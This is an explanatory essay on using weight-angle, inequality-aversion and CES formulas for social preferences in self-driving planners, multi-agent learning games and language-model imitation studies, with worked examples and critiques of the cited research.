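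Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a person behaves as if their weight angle had a tangent of β/(1 − β) when they are ahead and −α/(1 + α) when they are behind. With β = 0.6 and α = 1, the angles are 56.3° and −26.6°. If a planner infers one angle per driver, its estimate for this driver could change from prosocial to competitive when only who is ahead has changed.

Inequality aversion also makes past delays matter. Consider the merge where opening a gap delays the lane driver by 3 seconds and saves the other driver 8. If neither has lost any time so far, opening the gap would leave the lane driver 11 seconds worse off than the merging driver, so under Fehr and Schmidt's formula they refuse, however strongly they dislike inequality. If the merging driver has already lost 20 seconds on the ramp, opening the gap reduces the difference from 20 seconds to 9, and the lane driver agrees when β is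 above about 0.27. The usual formula gives a threshold of 20.6° in both cases. An engineer who adds inequality aversion to a planner therefore has to decide when to start counting each driver's delays.

### The same person with different partners

The standard questionnaire asks about an anonymous stranger. To find out how much the stranger's character matters, Ackermann and colleagues had 148 people complete the slider five times. Respondents first answered knowing nothing about the other person, then answered the same items for four people whose choices on the four-way question they had seen. Those four hadn't known that anyone would see their choices, so they had no reason to act generous in the hope of a reward.

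| What respondents knew about the other person | Average slider score | Average change | Scores that fell | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.1° | | | |
| Made the competitive choice | 12.4° | −9.4° | 59.8% | 23.6% |
| Made the individualistic choice | 17.7° | −4.0° | 47.5% | 29.9% |
| Made the prosocial choice | 28.7° | +7.3° | 15.3% | 69.4% |
| Made the altruistic choice | 28.5° | +7.3° | 15.8% | 65.5% |

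The researchers also used the tangent to convert each score into an exchange rate. The average rate was 0.42 for a stranger, 0.25 for someone competitive and 0.58 for someone prosocial. Respondents treated the altruist no better than the prosocial person, although the altruist had given away more.

About 10% of people didn't change their scores. The rest varied widely, but prosocial people mostly lowered their scores for selfish partners, and selfish people mostly raised theirs for generous ones. Noise alone would produce some of that pattern, because people who score unusually high the first time tend to score lower the next. But it can't explain why the average score falls with a competitive partner and rises with a prosocial one.

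Drivers can also see what kind of person they are dealing with. Suppose a driver in the lane normally has a weight angle of 25° and would open a gap for a merging car. If that car has just raced past a line of waiting traffic, and the lane driver's angle falls by 9.4° as the average score did, the angle is now 15.6° and the driver keeps the gap closed.

This creates a problem for a planner like the 2019 one, which estimates a driver's angle and then holds it constant while it compares plans. The planner may favor a pushy plan because the lane driver seems considerate, but being pushed may make that driver less considerate. The planner would detect the change only after the driver responded.

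Relationships matter as well as behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Sawyer, in which people's orientations differed greatly depending on whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger or an antagonist. They also cite an experiment in which Palestinians rejected offers from Israelis more often than offers from other Palestinians. A single score for each person averages over these differences, or leaves them out if the questionnaire mentions only a stranger.

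### When giving gets cheaper

Even with the same stranger, the weighted sum makes the odd prediction that people almost always give everything or nothing. Suppose someone at 45° has 100 tokens, each worth 1 point if they keep it. If each token is worth 2 points to the other person, they give away all 100. If it is worth half a point, they keep all 100. They might split the tokens only if each is worth exactly 1 point to the other person, because then they are indifferent between keeping and giving.

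Economists often use a more flexible formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) utility:

U = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In this formula, α is the weight on one's own payoff, and ρ controls how willing the person is to trade one payoff for the other. When ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and as ρ falls, unequal payoffs become less attractive. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) traces the formula's use in models of altruism to work including Andreoni and Miller's 2002 test of whether people's altruistic preferences are consistent.

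This table shows the best choice for three people who all give the other person's payoff the same weight as their own. Each pair gives the person's own points first.

| | Token worth ½ point to the other | Token worth 1 point | Token worth 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 100, 0 | Any split | 0, 200 |
| ρ close to 0 | 50, 25 | 50, 50 | 50, 100 |
| ρ far below 0 | 33, 33 | 50, 50 | 67, 67 |

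When giving becomes cheaper, the person with ρ = 1 gives more tokens, the person with ρ near 0 still gives half, and the person with a very low ρ gives fewer, because fewer tokens are enough to make the payoffs equal. All three would have a weight of 45° in the usual sense. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as having no concern for inequality, but that is true only of ρ = 1.)

A planner that has data on a driver making small sacrifices therefore can't predict from a weight alone what the driver will do when the size of the sacrifice changes. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has a similar weakness. When tokens have the same value to both people, it predicts that a person will give either half or nothing unless β is exactly 0.5, and Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some people in such experiments don't fit this pattern.

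### What does the other driver want?

All of these formulas need a number for the other person's payoff, so an engineer has to decide what is good for the other driver.

The goals in Li and colleagues' forced-merging planner, which has 22 driver types, include a safe distance, a short journey and a steady speed. Their considerate driver tries to help with all three because it doesn't know which of them the other driver cares about. *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving* (2022) counts crashes, speed and distance travelled. Neither accounts for a driver who would rather go slowly to enjoy the scenery.

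Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, think one mistake in earlier planners is counting the other driver's goals, such as reaching an exit, which they say are generally unobservable. They would count only what nearly every driver wants, including safety, comfort and following traffic rules.

This is reasonable when a car could be going anywhere, but a driver signalling at the end of a ramp has a fairly obvious goal. A lane driver who ignores that goal and counts only safety and comfort gives no weight to the 8 seconds they could save the merging driver. The distinction isn't completely clean either, because the reward for keeping to the rules includes maintaining speed, which also helps a driver arrive sooner.

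They also object that a single scale doesn't distinguish recklessness from selfishness. A selfish driver cares only about their own safety, while a reckless driver doesn't care about anyone's, including their own. The angle captures only the ratio of the weights on one's own and others' safety, so a driver with weights of 1 and 0 and one with weights of 0.1 and 0 are both at 0°.

If a driver's utility contains only those two payoffs, the difference doesn't matter, because shrinking both weights by the same factor never changes which option is best. It matters when the driver also has a goal outside the weighted sum. Tian and colleagues therefore use

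reward = λ × (cos φ × own safety and comfort + sin φ × other's safety and comfort) + own goal

The number λ sets how much safety and comfort matter compared with the goal. Suppose a lane change is worth 5 towards a driver's goal but reduces their own safety and comfort by 10. At 0°, a driver with λ = 1 stays in their lane, because 5 − 10 is negative, while one with λ = 0.3 changes lanes, because 5 − 3 is positive.

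### Testing the two-axis model

SocialDriveGen generates traffic for testing self-driving cars. A model that processes images and text describes a recorded scene, picks two vehicles and proposes a conflict between them. A language model turns the proposal into a reward for each driver's goal, and a third model generates paths that score well. The researchers varied λ and φ and measured the results on scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of real driving recordings.

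| λ | φ | Scenes with a close encounter | Highest acceleration | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0° | 67.3% | 8.11 m/s² | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 45° | 63.6% | 7.97 m/s² | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | −45° | 72.7% | 8.16 m/s² | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 65.5% | 8.17 m/s² | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0° | 69.1% | 8.28 m/s² | 0.69 |

(A close encounter means that the vehicles were less than 4 seconds from colliding.)

Lowering λ gives the goal more weight and, as expected, had a large effect on the goal reward. The differences in close encounters are much less convincing. Every percentage in that column is a multiple of 1/55, which suggests that the researchers used 55 scenes. If so, 67.3% and 63.6% differ by only two scenes. The researchers give no error margins.

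The accelerations are also close to emergency braking in every row, including the one for an ordinary selfish driver. The test shows that λ changes the traffic, but without a comparison to a one-axis model, it doesn't show that λ makes the traffic more realistic. The researchers also didn't vary both numbers at once, which is where a two-axis model ought to be most useful.

### Who counts as the other?

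On a busy road, "other's payoff" covers many people. Toghi and colleagues define it as a general function of everyone's payoffs, and an engineer has to choose the specific function.

Suppose a driver who opens a gap loses 3 seconds, saves a merging driver 8 seconds and delays each of two cars behind by 2 seconds. The merging car is 10 m away, and the cars behind are 20 m and 40 m away. The table shows the weight angle above which the driver opens the gap under different rules.

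| Rule for combining the other drivers | Combined benefit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the nearest car | 8.0 | 20.6° |
| Add everyone's payoffs | 4.0 | 36.9° |
| Average everyone's payoffs | 1.3 | 66.0° |
| Divide each by distance in tens of metres, then add | 6.5 | 24.8° |
| Divide each by distance in metres, then add | 0.65 | 77.8° |

A driver at 45° opens the gap under three of these rules and keeps it closed under the other two. If the nearest car were behind, a driver at any angle from 0° to 90° would keep the gap closed under the first rule.

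If the payoffs are added up, 45° still means maximising the total, but in heavy traffic the driver's own payoff becomes a small part of that total. Averaging, which Li and colleagues use, prevents this but lets bystanders affect the result when they shouldn't. With only the merging driver present, the threshold is 20.6°. If an unaffected car appears nearby, the average benefit drops from 8 seconds to 4 and the threshold rises to 36.9°, although nothing about the decision has changed. An earlier version of their planner pairs each driver only with adjacent vehicles, so cars further back don't count.

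*Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving* divides each vehicle's payoff by its distance raised to a chosen power and adds the results. This sensibly gives more weight to nearby cars, which a driver is more likely to affect. But measuring distance in tens of metres instead of metres changes the threshold by 53° unless the engineer also rescales the payoffs.

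Fehr and Schmidt face the same problem and divide their inequality penalties by the number of other people, so that the penalties don't grow with the size of the group. In a laboratory, the other players are the natural comparison group, but a driver on a motorway could be comparing themselves with the car in front, the whole queue or the people in the faster lane.

### Caring, duties and limits on harm

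A weight on outcomes describes what someone is willing to trade, but not why. A driver may make room out of kindness, habit or fear of a scraped door. All three motives lead to the same behaviour when a lorry merges, but the frightened driver may not make room for a cyclist.

A single weight leaves out duties, which don't depend on how people's gains and losses add up. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing where drivers have to stop. Stopping would delay a line of 12 cars by 5 seconds each, or 60 seconds in total, and save the pedestrian 20 seconds. A driver who maximises joint gain would keep going, but the pedestrian still has priority, and most people would think badly of a driver who used this calculation to justify not stopping.

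Limits on harm, such as the 2019 planner's safety constraints, rule out some actions before the planner compares the rest. SocialDriveGen instead includes safety in the part of the reward that λ multiplies, so a driver with λ = 0.3 gives less weight to both their own safety and the other driver's. That is useful for simulating dangerous drivers, but it would be a bad way to control a real car.

### Altruism and fairness in learning agents

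Wei and colleagues tested whether agents do better with two kinds of concern for others than with one. In their game Cleanup, two agents earn a reward for each apple they collect. Apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the other.

The researchers gave the agents the CES utility with a weight of 0.3 on their own reward, 0.7 on the other agent's, and some concern for fairness (ρ = 0.2). They compared these agents with three other kinds: selfish agents, agents that maximise the average reward, and inequality-averse agents based on Fehr and Schmidt's model. They trained each kind ten times on a version of the game where cleaning failed half the time.

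| Agents | Total reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Average reward | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequality aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

The agents that tried to maximise the average reward ended up with a lower average than the agents that also cared about fairness. Their goal was the right one for raising the average, but they learned a poor solution in which one agent did all the cleaning and the other collected the apples. Caring about fairness seems to have helped the other agents find a better solution.

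A separate comparison shows the effect of fairness more clearly. The researchers fixed each agent's weight on its own reward at 0.3 and lowered ρ from 1 (the plain weighted sum) to −0.2. Total cleaning hardly changed, but the agents shared the cleaning and the apples more equally.

In a second game, Harvest, the agents have to avoid picking apples so fast that the apples stop growing back. Altruism solved most of the problem, and fairness made little difference except at an extreme setting. All the agents in a game had the same preferences, and the fair altruists tended not to punish free riders, so these results don't show how fair altruists would do against a selfish partner.

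### Giving language models a slider score

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether slider answers help language models imitate people. It used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. The player who ends it takes 75% of a shared pot and leaves 25% for the other. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass.

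If the first player expects the second to end the game on the next turn, passing lowers the first player's score by 10 points and raises the second's by 50. A weight angle above 11.3° therefore predicts that the first player will pass. The same calculation gives thresholds of 23.2°, 29.1°, 32.5° and 34.7° for turns two to five, so people should become more likely to stop as the game goes on.

The researchers had data from 326 people who had each played one of two versions of a game. If nobody ends the game, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. The researchers asked eight language models to play, first without extra information and then with the slider answers of people from the experiment. They compared how often the models and the people ended the game at each turn.

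With the slider answers, the average error fell by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the version that ends with equal shares. Higher slider scores generally made the models less likely to stop, except on the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where passing would hurt both players.

Before these improvements, the models matched people poorly. Even with the slider answers, six of the eight models matched people less well than random choice did in the version of the game that ends with nothing, and three did in the other version. One of the two best results came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which had failed the experiment's comprehension test most of the time, so a close match doesn't prove that a model understood the game.

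The test also can't show whether one number is enough, because the prompt included all six slider answers and the label along with the score, and the researchers didn't try the score alone. Two people with the same score can give different answers, and a model could have used those differences.

The models' own slider scores changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options or asked for a prediction instead of a choice, and on average the scores had no detectable relation to how the models played by default. A language model can apparently use a description of someone's social preferences without having stable social preferences of its own.

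### The case for one number

Each addition to the formula makes it harder to estimate from a few seconds of driving. Take the merge in which one driver has already lost 20 seconds, and use the formula with a weight a on the other's payoff and a weight b on inequality. The lane driver opens the gap if

8a + 11b > 3

A driver with a = 0.5 and b = 0 opens the gap, and so does one with a = 0 and b = 0.5, so the planner can't infer from the open gap which driver it is dealing with. Each added parameter also multiplies the computation. With 20 candidate values per parameter, a planner has to solve 20 games to estimate one parameter, 400 for two and 8,000 for three.

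A more complex model can fit recorded traffic better but predict new traffic worse, because some of what it fits is noise. The ten-parameter model of drivers in Washington, D.C. had a related problem with its weight on avoiding conflicts.

Fehr and Schmidt make a similar choice. They accept that intentions matter to people and that modeling them would be desirable, but leave them out to keep the model "simple and tractable". An earlier model by Rabin included intentions and, as a result, worked only for a restricted class of two-player games. Fehr and Schmidt's simpler formula can handle markets and large groups.

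One weight is also easier to explain and audit. An engineer can tell a passenger that the car will lose up to 1 second to save another driver 1 second, and a tester can check this in a merge. With separate numbers for altruism, inequality, reciprocity and the size of the sacrifice, a tester would have to vary how long each driver had waited, how they had behaved and how much the car had to give up. If the car behaved unexpectedly, it would be harder to tell which number was the cause.
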